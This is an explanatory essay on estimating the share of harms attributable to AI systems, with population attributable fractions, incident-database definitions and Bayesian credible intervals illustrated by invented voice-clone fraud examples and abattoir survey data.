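# Estimating the share of harms attributable to an AI system from imperfect incident data

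## What a population attributable fraction measures

The population attributable fraction (PAF) is the proportion of all cases of a harm in a population that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Epidemiologists devised it for disease. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) gives an early example, Richard Doll's estimate for smoking and lung cancer in England and Wales. Doll calculated that 1,875 of 11,189 lung cancer deaths would still have occurred if nobody had smoked. The PAF was (11,189 − 1,875)/11,189, or 83%.

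For an AI system, the same question might be how many of the people who lost money to fraud last year would have kept it if nobody had used a particular AI tool. The arithmetic is the same, but the data are much worse, because many incidents are never recorded and existing records often leave it unclear whether AI was used.

An *incident* is one occurrence of the harm under study, whether or not anyone recorded it. A *record* is an entry in an incident database or complaints register. It may be wrong, duplicate another entry, or stand for many incidents. *Exposure* means using the AI system or coming into contact with it.

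### Risk, relative risk and the fraction

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a bank has 10,000 customers, and 2,500 of them use an AI tool for investment advice. Over one year, some customers lose savings to a fraudulent scheme.

| | Used the AI tool | Did not use it | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost savings | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Lost nothing | 2,400 | 7,350 | 9,750 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

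The risk of a harm is the probability that a person suffers it within a stated period. Benichou (2007) points out in *Biostatistics and epidemiology* that a risk has no interpretation without that period. Here the one-year risk is 100/2,500, or 4%, among users of the tool and 150/7,500, or 2%, among everyone else. For all the bank's customers, it is 2.5%. The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, so in this table RR = 4%/2% = 2.

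The PAF compares the overall risk with the risk in the absence of the exposure:

PAF = (overall risk − risk without the exposure) / overall risk = (2.5% − 2%) / 2.5% = 20%

Counting the losses directly gives the same answer. If the 2,500 users had faced the non-users' risk of 2%, they would have suffered 50 losses instead of 100. The total would have been 200 instead of 250, a reduction of one fifth.

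The PAF is easy to confuse with two other percentages from the same table. An incident is *AI-linked* if it meets a stated definition of AI involvement, such as the victim having used the tool. The *AI-linked share* of incidents is then 100/250, or 40%. Of those 100 incidents, 50 would have happened anyway, so the *attributable fraction among the exposed*, which equals 1 − 1/RR, is 50%. It would be true to report that AI was involved in 40% of the incidents, but a reader who took this to mean that AI caused 40% of them would overestimate the share it caused by a factor of two. If the tool were harmless (RR = 1), the PAF would be zero, but users of the tool would still account for about a quarter of the incidents because a quarter of the customers use it.

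The 20% figure has its causal meaning only if three conditions listed by Benichou hold: the estimate is unbiased, the exposure causes the harm rather than merely accompanying it, and removing the exposure leaves people's other risk factors unchanged. The third condition is doubtful for an AI tool, because customers who lost the tool might turn to another source of bad advice.

As Benichou notes, the PAFs for different risk factors can add up to more than 100%. Suppose that some of the losses required both bad advice from the tool and a failure by the bank to query an odd payment. Removing either would have prevented those losses, so they count towards both the tool's fraction and the bank's. A PAF of 20% for the tool therefore doesn't limit the fraction for all other causes to 80%.

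Researchers use many names for the same quantity. Benichou mentions a count of up to 16 and prefers "attributable risk", a term that some other authors use for the plain difference between two rates, so it helps to check the formula before comparing two published figures.

### Two formulas for the same number

Analysts seldom have the whole table, and two rearrangements of the definition let them work from parts of it. Morton Levin introduced the first in 1953, for smoking and lung cancer. With e for the exposed share of the population,

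PAF = e(RR − 1) / (1 + e(RR − 1))

If r is the risk without the exposure, exposed people have a risk of RR × r. The overall risk is the average of the two groups' risks, weighted by group size. This is e × RR × r + (1 − e) × r, which simplifies to r(1 + e(RR − 1)). The PAF is the overall risk minus r, divided by the overall risk. The r cancels, leaving e(RR − 1)/(1 + e(RR − 1)). For the bank, e = 0.25 and RR = 2, so the PAF is 0.25/1.25 = 20%.

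Levin's formula shows how much the PAF depends on how common the exposure is. If three quarters of the customers used the same tool, with the same relative risk of 2, the PAF would be 0.75/1.75, or 43%. If only one customer in forty used it, the PAF would be about 2.4%. Benichou therefore warns against applying one population's PAF to another, whereas a relative risk transfers better.

Olli Miettinen's form starts from the harmed people instead of the whole population:

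PAF = (exposed share of cases) × (1 − 1/RR)

In the table, 100 of the 250 cases are exposed, and 1 − 1/RR is one half, so the PAF is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% again. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) explain this product in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*. Removing an exposure can prevent cases only among the people who had it, so the PAF is the share of cases that are exposed multiplied by the proportion by which those people's risk would have dropped without the exposure.

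The two forms agree here because users and non-users differ only in their use of the tool. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* (Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues, 2026) states that the formulas are equivalent when there is no confounding, meaning no third factor affects both who is exposed and who comes to harm. When there is confounding, Miettinen's form can still give the right answer with a suitably adjusted relative risk, but Levin's in general does not.

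### Sorting errors, and what a credible interval is

Finding the exposed share of cases requires deciding, for each record, whether AI was involved. When there are thousands of records, this is increasingly done with a language model. A *classifier* is whatever sorts the records, whether a person, a keyword search or a model, and it can make two kinds of error.

In an invented set of 1,000 records, 400 are truly AI-linked. The classifier flags 360 of those 400, so its *sensitivity*, the probability that it flags an AI-linked record, is 360/400, or 90%. Of the other 600 records, it wrongly flags 30 and leaves 570 unflagged. Its *specificity*, the probability that it leaves a record unflagged when the record is not AI-linked, is 570/600, or 95%, and its false-positive rate is 5%. Its *positive predictive value*, the probability that a flagged record is truly AI-linked, is 360/390, or about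 92%.

The flagged share, 39%, is close to the true 40% only because the 40 misses happen to nearly offset the 30 false alarms. In another set of 1,000 records, where only 20 are AI-linked, the same classifier would flag 18 of the 20 and 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 18 of those 67 flags, or 27%, would be correct, and an analyst who took the flagged share at face value would report 6.7% when the true share is 2%. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, but its predictive value is much lower in the second because AI-linked records are rarer. A predictive value measured on one set of records therefore can't be applied to another set with a different mix.

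Apart from such errors, limited data leave uncertainty, which Bayesian statistics expresses with probabilities. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an analyst gives to the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The *posterior* is the updated set, with more weight on values that would have made the observed data likely and less on the others. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains the unknown quantity with 95% probability, given the data, the model and the prior.

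In an invented example, an analyst wants to estimate the AI-linked share of a large file of records, and her prior treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. She draws 20 records at random, reads them closely enough to be sure of each, and finds that 8 are AI-linked. Her posterior then centres near 40%, with a 95% credible interval from about 22% to 62%. If she had read 200 records and found 80, the interval would run from about 33% to 47%. The choice of prior matters more with 20 records than with 200, where it hardly matters unless the prior was very confident. If the data carry no information about a quantity, its posterior is the same as its prior, however many records she reads.

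Epidemiological papers more often report *confidence* intervals, which look the same. But the 95% is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true value over many repetitions of the study, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

### What AI incident databases contain

Work on AI harms often refers to three public collections. The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is modelled on transport accident registers. Its examples include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. Volunteers and staff submit news articles and other documents, and human editors group them into one entry per event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm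 in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, but they do not judge whether the allegations are true.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an almost fully automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories that mention AI. Language models then classify each cluster as an incident (harm occurred), a hazard (harm could plausibly have occurred) or an unrelated event. An article that appears more than four days after the event will probably become a separate entry.

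The third, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses a language model to label about 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. It collects no incidents of its own, so adding its total to that of the AI Incident Database would count the same events twice.

The size of these collections depends heavily on who counts the incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, plus 5,312 hazards. Some months later, for *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD entries for actual harm and merged duplicates across databases. That left 6,129 OECD incidents since 2016, and 9,001 in total after adding the AI Incident Database and a third repository.

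A single entry can also represent many events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found twelve matching entries from 2025. Their program estimated that those twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Two entries about entire platforms accounted for nearly all of that estimate.

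For a PAF, though, the more serious problem is that the databases exclude some of the necessary data by design. If the bank's customers were the whole world, the AI Incident Database would contain at most the 100 losses among users of the tool. It would exclude the other 150 losses, which involved no AI, and the 9,750 customers who lost nothing. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database is not "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates". A general register, such as a regulator's file of fraud complaints, could hold all 250 losses. A classifier could then sort them into AI-linked and other, which would give the exposed share of cases, 40%. But the register would still omit customers who used the tool and came to no harm.

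Miettinen's form shows exactly where this leaves the analyst. Records that cover the harm both with and without AI can inform the first factor, the exposed share of cases. They cannot inform the second, which depends on the relative risk. Keep the 250 losses as they are, 100 among users and 150 among non-users, and change only the number of customers who use the tool:

| Users of the tool, out of 10,000 (invented) | Risk among users | Risk among non-users | RR | PAF |
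|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.7% | 6 | 33% |
| 2,500 | 4% | 2% | 2 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1 | 0% |

The complaints file is identical in all three rows. The analyst can learn from it only that the PAF is below 40%, because 1 − 1/RR is always less than one.

Epidemiologists face the same gap when they start from a list of patients. They fill it with a case-control study, in which they recruit controls, people from the same population who do not have the disease, and ask them about their exposure too. A register of incidents is equivalent to the cases in such a study, without the controls. An analyst who has only the register can still put a prior on the relative risk and compute a credible interval for the PAF, but all the information about the relative risk in that interval will come from the prior.

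## Defining the harm, the AI exposure and the comparison

In the bank example, we knew the population (10,000 customers), the period (one year), the harm (a loss of savings) and the exposure (one particular tool). With real incidents the analyst has to choose these, and her choices can change the answer more than any later statistical correction. Before counting, she should write down what event counts as the harm, who is at risk of it, over what period, what qualifies as AI involvement, and what the world would look like without the exposure. Otherwise she may drift towards definitions that give the answer she expected.

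Voice-clone fraud is a good test case for asking what share of losses is due to AI, because fraudsters were phoning grandparents and pretending to be a grandson in trouble long before voice-cloning tools existed. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes a version in which an offender collects recordings of someone from social media, trains an audio model to imitate the voice, and sends distressed voicemails to that person's close contacts asking for money. Less than 30 seconds of recorded speech can be enough to clone a voice, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026).

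### A question that can be counted

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template called SORT. The letters stand for the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (which of them actually face the danger), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For this fraud it might read:

> Among adults living in the United States who receive a call or voice message from someone posing as a relative or friend in trouble, how many send money each calendar year?

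The question deliberately leaves out AI because the harm has to be one that can happen without it. AI involvement is then a separate fact about each incident. Mengesha and colleagues' own question about investment fraud covers only people "exposed to online investment scams involving AI-generated deepfake media". That suits their aim of tracking whether a particular AI harm is growing, but a PAF also needs the incidents without AI in its denominator. If the risk event were "loses money to a cloned voice", every incident would involve cloning by definition, and the PAF would be 100% whatever the data.

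Mengesha and colleagues compare SORT to PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), a template from medical research. SORT has no comparison element because counting a trend doesn't require one. An analyst estimating a PAF has to add it.

Limiting the question to individual adults excludes companies, and with them some very large losses. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* lists a 2020 case in which a director's cloned voice and forged emails persuaded a bank branch manager to authorise 17 transfers, for a loss of US$35 million.

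The risk event needs an equally careful definition. *Small models, big threats* presents voice-cloning fraud as affecting about 25% of Americans, but this includes people who merely know someone who has experienced such a scam, so one victim with ten friends could be counted eleven times. Near misses can also change the count. In *CSETv0*, an early set of labels for 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, annotators found harm in 41 entries and near misses in 15, and could not tell in the other 44. An analyst could therefore start from 41 events, or from 56 if near misses are included.

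She also has to decide what counts as one incident. If a gang uses the same cloned voice on 300 people, Atherton and McGregor allow the AI Incident Database to hold one entry for the campaign and another for a single well-documented victim. Adding the two would count that victim twice. For the question above, a sensible unit is one victim of one deception, however many transfers the victim makes.

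The choice of date can also change the year in which an incident is counted. A scam call in December may lead to a payment in January and a complaint in March. Dating fraud by the first payment is a workable rule. Atherton and McGregor date an entry by the harmful event where they can, and otherwise by a complaint or news report. Some harms have no clear dates. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended.

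A very precise question may match hardly any records. Mengesha and colleagues suggest loosening the question when partial matches greatly outnumber full ones. This is reasonable, but it changes what the PAF measures, so analysts have to report the new wording with the result.

### What counts as AI involvement

There was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Three widely used definitions differ most in how they link the AI system to the harm.

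Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor add that the system does not have to be the sole or dominant cause.

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition includes no explicit test of whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

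*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has the strictest wording. It requires that the harm be directly linked to the AI's behaviour and would not have occurred without it. This excludes the crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi in 2017, because staff caused it by failing to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The definition does cover the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's software had difficulty recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

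The following invented cases show how the definitions can disagree. The verdicts are plausible readings, and an editor might argue with some of them.

| Invented case | AI Incident Database | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman pays because she recognises her son's cloned voice. She would have hung up on a stranger. | Incident | Incident | AI harm |
| A man pays after a call in a cloned voice, but any young man's voice would have convinced him. | Probably an incident | Incident | Not an AI harm |
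| An actor imitates the son, reading a script that a chatbot polished. | Probably not | Arguable | Not an AI harm |
| A bank clerk stops the payment after a call in a cloned voice. | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | AI harm (near miss) |

The easily convinced man would have lost his money even without the clone, so CSET would not count his loss as an AI harm. But without the clone, the loss would not have happened in substantially the same way, so the AI Incident Database could reasonably include it.

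Figures reported by Mengesha and colleagues show how much the AI-linked share of harms can depend on the definition. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud. About 4,400 of them (6%) mention AI, while about 62,000 (85%) concern a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The lower share is probably too low because victims often cannot tell whether the offender used AI, and the higher share is probably too high because it counts every fraud of that type as AI-linked.

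A definition can also be too broad to use. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues count "any use of AI by an attacker" and assume that AI now assists practically all sophisticated attacks. That may well be true, but it leaves hardly any attacks without AI for comparison.

CSET's strict wording causes a different problem for a PAF because it already includes the causal judgement. If AI-linked incidents are by definition those that would not have occurred without AI, the attributable fraction among the exposed is 100%, and multiplying by 1 − 1/RR would make the same correction twice. The judgement is also hard to make for single cases because, as Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, point out, nobody observed what would have happened without the AI, and it may be impossible to know. It is safer to define involvement by something evidence could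 in principle settle, such as "the caller used a synthetic imitation of a real person's voice", and to use the comparison to assess causation.

### The world without the exposure

Removing one voice-cloning product is very different from removing all of them, because offenders may switch.

In a hypothetical year, 1,000 people lose money to callers posing as relatives. Product A supplies the voice in 200 cases, its rival, product B, supplies it in another 200, and the remaining 600 involve no AI. If only A disappeared, the offenders in 160 of its cases would switch to B and succeed just as before. In the other 40, they would imitate the relatives themselves, which would fool only a quarter of the same victims, so 10 would still lose money. Removing A would therefore prevent 30 losses, a population attributable fraction (PAF) of 3%. If both products disappeared, the offenders in all 400 cases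 would imitate the relatives themselves, and 100 victims would still lose money. Removing both would therefore prevent 300 losses, a PAF of 30%.

Both figures are right, but a regulator considering action against A alone needs the 3%, while one considering rules for all voice cloning needs the 30%. The figure for A depends heavily on how many fraudsters would switch to B. It would be 15% if none did and zero if all did. Data on how often fraudsters change tools are hard to find, so an analyst will usually have to assume a rate and show how the result varies with it.

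The PAF formulas do not solve this problem because they assume that, without the exposure, exposed people would face the same risk as unexposed people. Here the unexposed people are those who received a call made without product A. Offenders used B for some of these calls and an actor for others. There is no reason to expect that mix to match what A's users would do if they lost A.

Offenders may also switch crimes. Someone who can no longer clone voices might send fake bank texts instead. The question above covers only calls and voice messages from supposed relatives and friends, so some losses would be counted as prevented in its PAF when they had moved to another kind of fraud. A wider risk event, such as any fraud by phone or message, would include those losses.

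Removing a technology can also remove its benefits. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis of autonomous vehicles would subtract the harm avoided when these vehicles replace human drivers. Removing all AI would also remove the AI systems that banks use to detect suspicious payments, so it could prevent fewer frauds on net than the number AI now assists.

Sometimes the right comparison is with a different version of the system rather than with its removal. For Hoffmann and Frase, a harm also qualifies if it would not have occurred had the system "behaved in a different way". In the Uber case, asking whether a human driver would have hit the pedestrian is different from asking whether better software would have. For a voice-cloning product, a realistic alternative might be the same product with a check that the owner of the voice has consented. The exposure would then be cloning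 without that check, and its PAF could differ from that of cloning as a whole.

### Excess and etiologic fractions

Suppose a gang uses a cloned voice to take a woman's money in March. Without the clone, a gang member would have phoned her in September, imitated her son and taken the same amount. Cloning therefore makes no difference to a count of victims on 31 December, even though the cloned voice is clearly how she lost her money.

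Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, separate the two ideas. An *excess* case would not have occurred by a given time without the exposure. An *etiologic* case is one the exposure helped cause, even if it only brought forward a harm that would have happened later. The woman's loss is etiologic. It is also an excess case if the count stops in June, but not if it runs to December. The PAF is based on excess cases, so its value depends on the period covered.

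To state this exactly, let A₀ be the number of exposed cases that the exposure did not affect. A₁ is the number that it brought forward but that would still have occurred by the end of the period, and A₂ is the number that would not have occurred by then. If M is the total number of cases,

excess fraction = A₂ / M

etiologic fraction = (A₁ + A₂) / M

Greenland and Robins illustrate the difference with military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six of those in the last five years. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so A₂ is 6 and the excess fraction among the exposed is 25%. The radiation may have caused six cases and contributed nothing to the other 18, in which case the etiologic fraction is also 25%. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years. The last six cases would then otherwise have occurred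 after the 20 years ended, and the radiation would have contributed to all 24. The etiologic fraction would be 100%, even though the data are the same.

A perfect comparison group shows how many cases to expect without the exposure, which is A₀ + A₁, but not how many belong to A₀ and how many to A₁. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not help. To split the 18, a researcher needs strong assumptions about how radiation leads to leukaemia. For fraud, the analyst would need to know which victims the gang would have reached later by other means. One exception is an outbreak of food poisoning in which nobody could have fallen ill without the contaminated food, so both fractions are 100%. Otherwise, if the exposure never prevents a case, the excess fraction is only a lower limit for the etiologic fraction.

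Substitution between tools widens the gap. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun caused his death, even if the shell would have killed him anyway. The 160 losses that would otherwise have happened through product B are much like this death. Product A's PAF excludes them, even though the victims heard voices cloned by product A.

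A court may instead want to know the *probability of causation*, which is the probability that the exposure caused a particular claimant's harm. The formula 1 − 1/RR gives the excess fraction, which can differ from this probability. Greenland and Robins discuss legislation that would grant full compensation only if the probability of causation exceeded 50%. If 1 − 1/RR were used to calculate it, the relative risk would have to exceed 2. In the leukaemia example the excess fraction is 25%, so nobody would receive anything, even if the radiation had taken five years of healthy life from each of the 24 people.

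The etiologic fraction among the exposed is the correct probability of causation for an exposed case picked at random, but it is an average over many people. One victim may have a recording of a perfect imitation of her son, while another barely heard the caller, and the average does not reflect that difference. The PAF is even less suitable as a probability for one victim, because its denominator includes people who never heard a cloned voice.

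The shortcut also requires a ratio of risks, but analysts sometimes have a ratio of rates instead, such as deaths per person per year. Greenland and Robins give the example of an exposure that halves everyone's survival time, with a constant death rate in each group. The rate doubles, so putting the rate ratio into the formula gives 50%. Over a period as long as the average survival time without the exposure, however, the excess fraction is only 27%, while the etiologic fraction is 100%. When harms are rare over the period studied, the two ratios are nearly equal, so either gives about the same excess fraction.

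All these fractions count cases regardless of their size. If a victim would have lost $500 to a human impersonator but lost $5,000 to a cloned voice, there is no excess incident, even though cloning increased her loss by $4,500. An analyst who cares about money should estimate the fraction of the money lost that is attributable to AI.

### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

Fraud often depends on more than one factor. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services, one participant describes a scam attack on her boyfriend. The fraudsters coordinated calls and texts, and they seemed legitimate because they used details from data breaches.

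Suppose that, of 100 frauds, 70 need both a cloned voice and a leaked phone list, 10 need only the clone, 15 need only the list, and 5 need neither. Removing voice cloning would prevent 80 frauds, a PAF of 80%. Removing the leaked list would prevent 85, a PAF of 85%. Removing both would prevent 95 frauds, but the two PAFs add up to 165% because, as in the bank example, the 70 frauds that need both causes count towards each PAF.

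By contrast, products A and B each have a PAF of 3% but a joint PAF of 30%, if B's users would switch as readily as A's. Adding separate PAFs overstates the joint effect when a harm needs both causes, and understates it when one cause can replace the other.

This matters when the fractions determine who pays. Greenland and Robins give the example of smoking and asbestos, whose fractions for lung cancer add up to more than one among people exposed to both. If each responsible party paid its own fraction of a victim's loss, the victim could receive more than she lost. They propose counting the joint cases once and dividing them in an agreed proportion. An even split of the 70 joint frauds would assign 10 + 35 = 45% of the losses to the cloning tool and 15 + 35 = 50% to the leaked list. But the proportion is a legal choice that incident data cannot settle. Greenland and Robins note that courts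 in the asbestos cases usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full.

The attributable fraction for one cause also depends on how common the other causes are. The gene for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, leads to severe intellectual disability only if the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population whose diet was uniformly low in phenylalanine, the gene's attributable fraction would be close to zero. Precautions taken by families can have a similar effect on the fraction for voice cloning. Another participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* knew of older people who had received fake emergency calls in AI-generated voices, and her family later agreed on code words to identify genuine calls for help. If most families did the same, the PAF for voice cloning could fall sharply even if the tools did not change.

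## Computing the fraction and its credible interval from accurate data

Once the harm, the exposure and the comparison are defined, the fraction is easy to compute from accurate data. The best data come from a random sample in which the researcher knows for certain who was exposed and who was harmed. AI incident data are rarely this good, so the example here comes from New Zealand's sheep abattoirs.

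Workers there can catch leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that often causes flu-like symptoms, from infected animals. Dreyfus and colleagues published a survey of 380 workers in 2014. *Bayesian Inference for Population Attributable Measures from Under-identified Models* (Pirikahu, Jones and Hazelton, 2021) uses this survey to show how credible intervals depend on how researchers collect the data. A blood test for exposure can give wrong results, but the calculations in this section treat it as accurate.

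| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the bacteria | 22 | 25 | 47 |
| Not exposed | 82 | 251 | 333 |
| Total | 104 | 276 | 380 |

The overall risk of illness is 104/380, or 27.37%, and the risk among unexposed workers is 82/333, or 24.62%. The PAF is therefore (27.37 − 24.62)/27.37, or about 10%. If the 47 exposed workers had had the same risk as the unexposed workers, they would have had about 11.6 cases instead of 22. Removing the exposure would therefore have prevented about 10.4 of the 104 cases.

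Miettinen's form gives the same answer. The exposed share of cases is 22/104, or 21.2%, and the relative risk is 46.8%/24.6%, or 1.90. Multiplying 0.212 by (1 − 1/1.90) gives 0.10.

### The interval for a random sample

A survey that takes a random sample at one point in time is called cross-sectional. Every worker in it falls into one of four cells, and the unknowns are the four cells' shares of the whole population: a (exposed and ill), b (exposed and well), c (unexposed and ill) and d (unexposed and well). They add up to 1. In these terms,

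PAF = 1 − [c/(c + d)] / (a + c)

where c/(c + d) is the risk among the unexposed and a + c is the overall risk.

The analyst needs a prior for all four shares at once. The usual choice is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to 1 and has one parameter for each cell. Under Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1), every possible set of four shares is equally plausible. The posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, and its parameters are the prior's parameters plus the observed counts. Here the posterior is Dirichlet(23, 26, 83, 252), so the prior has the same effect as one extra worker in each cell.

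The rest is simulation:

1. Draw one set of shares (a, b, c, d) from the posterior.
2. Compute the PAF from that set.
3. Repeat this many times. Pirikahu and colleagues use 10,000 draws.
4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% credible interval.

Three invented draws show what the computer does:

| a | b | c | d | Overall risk | Unexposed risk | PAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
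| 6% | 7% | 21% | 66% | 27% | 24.1% | 10.6% |
| 5% | 8% | 23% | 64% | 28% | 26.4% | 5.6% |
| 7% | 6% | 20% | 67% | 27% | 23.0% | 14.9% |

For the abattoir data, the credible interval runs from about 3.5% to 18%. Dreyfus and colleagues reported a conventional confidence interval of 2% to 16%. With a smaller sample, some draws would be negative, meaning the exposure protects people. The analyst should keep those draws, because throwing them away amounts to assuming that the exposure can't protect anyone.

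Each PAF has to be computed from an overall risk and an unexposed risk that come from the same joint draw. Because 82 of the 104 ill workers were unexposed, the two risks largely rise and fall together, and their ratio is known much more precisely than either risk. Drawing them separately would lose this correlation and give an interval from about −15% to 30%, roughly three times too wide.

Intervals are also too narrow when analysts treat the exposed share of the population as exactly known and allow only for uncertainty in the risks. Pirikahu (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Population Based Measures of Risk Reduction*, found that intervals from a published method of this kind missed the true value too often when the exposure had a large effect.

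### How often the intervals contain the true value

Researchers usually test an interval method by its *coverage*. They pick a true value, simulate thousands of data sets from it, and count how often the resulting intervals contain that value. A 95% interval should contain it about 95% of the time.

Pirikahu, Jones and colleagues (2016) tested the Dirichlet method against the standard alternatives in *Bayesian methods of confidence interval construction for the population attributable risk*, and Pirikahu's thesis gives the results in detail. The results are for the population attributable *risk* (PAR), the overall risk minus the unexposed risk. The PAR is the numerator of the PAF formula and equals 2.7 percentage points for the abattoir workers. The same draws produce both measures, but the coverage figures below may not carry over exactly to the PAF.

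Most of the alternatives are Wald-type intervals, which are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They differ in how they calculate the standard error. The delta method approximates it with calculus, while the bootstrap resamples the data many times and measures how much the estimate varies. The percentile bootstrap takes the interval directly from the resampled estimates, without calculating a standard error.

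The choice of interval method hardly matters for the abattoir data. The delta method gives an interval for the PAR of 0.75 to 4.74 percentage points, the ordinary bootstrap 0.76 to 4.73, and the percentile bootstrap 1.01 to 4.90.

The choice of method matters much more when there are few cases. Pirikahu simulated samples of 380 people for 729 combinations of risks and exposure. Coverage fell below 87% in 11 combinations for each of the conventional methods, but in none for the Bayesian one. When only five exposed and five unexposed people were expected to be ill, the Bayesian intervals covered the true value more than 95% of the time, and all the others covered it less than 95% of the time. Raising the sample to 1,000 while keeping five cases in each group changed very little, so the number of cases matters more than the sample size. The delta method reached only about 90% coverage with ten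 cases in each group and came close to 95% with twenty.

The Bayesian intervals were slightly wider, which probably explains part of their advantage. With five cases in each group, their average width was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the delta method.

Saari (2025), in *Bayesian and Bootstrap Methods for Estimating Population Attributable Risk*, repeated the comparison with samples as small as 16. At that size, Bayesian coverage was mostly between 90% and 98%, while bootstrap coverage rarely exceeded 80%. The gap narrowed as the samples grew. Resampling so few people can produce a data set with no unexposed people, which makes the formula divide by zero, and the Bayesian prior prevents this. For the PAF itself, Saari cites a 2001 comparison by Lui, which found that five conventional intervals, including a Wald interval, all fell short of their stated coverage.

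With the Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) prior, the Bayesian interval can also miss the true value far too often. Pirikahu imagined a city with a contaminated water supply, where 95% of people drink the water, 95% of those who drink it fall ill, and 0.1% of the others do. The true PAR is 90 percentage points. With 1,000 people, coverage was 94.6% for the delta method and 83.5% for the Bayesian method.

This happens because a prior can be flat on the four cells without being flat on the quantity of interest. Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) makes a PAR near zero much more plausible than one near 100 percentage points, so it pulls the estimate down. In this example, very few people avoided the water, so adding one imaginary ill person to that group noticeably changes the estimate. A different prior, which makes all values of the PAR about equally plausible, restored coverage to 95.1%, though it did worse than the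 usual prior when there were few cases. Pirikahu recommends plotting what a prior implies for the PAR before using it. An analyst who wants the PAF should also plot what the prior implies for the PAF. This takes a few lines of code that draw from the prior instead of the posterior and compute the fraction for each draw.

### What other study designs leave unknown

A random sample is inefficient when the harm is rare. If one bank customer in a thousand is defrauded each year, a survey of 1,000 customers will include about one victim. Researchers therefore often decide in advance how many people of each kind to recruit, which limits what can be estimated from the data.

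| Design | How it might work for fraud | What the data can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional | Survey a random sample of customers about AI use and losses | Nothing the formula needs |
| Case-control | Recruit 100 victims and 100 other customers, and ask both about AI use | How common the harm is |
| Cohort | Follow 500 users of a tool and 500 non-users for a year | How common the exposure is |

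In a case-control study, the proportion of victims is whatever the researcher chose. The study does show how common the exposure is among people with and without the harm. If s is the exposed share of cases and e is the exposed share of the whole population, the PAF is

PAF = (s − e) / (1 − e)

This follows from Bayes' theorem, which says that the unexposed risk equals the overall risk multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − e). The study gives s directly. But e is a weighted average of the exposed shares among the ill and the well, and the analyst needs to know how many people are ill to set the weights.

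Pirikahu and colleagues illustrate this by treating the abattoir data as if they came from a case-control study, with 104 ill and 276 well workers recruited by design. The exposed share is then 21.2% among the ill and 9.1% among the well. The same counts give very different fractions depending on what the analyst assumes about illness in the whole workforce:

| Assumed share of workers who are ill | Implied share exposed | PAF |
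|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| 27.4% (as in the actual survey) | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 15.1% | 7.1% |

A Bayesian analyst replaces the single assumption with a prior. The usual prior for a single share is a *beta distribution*, which is a Dirichlet distribution with two categories. Adding the counts to flat priors gives posteriors for the exposed share of Beta(23, 83) among the ill and Beta(26, 252) among the well. The posterior for the prevalence of illness is the same as its prior.

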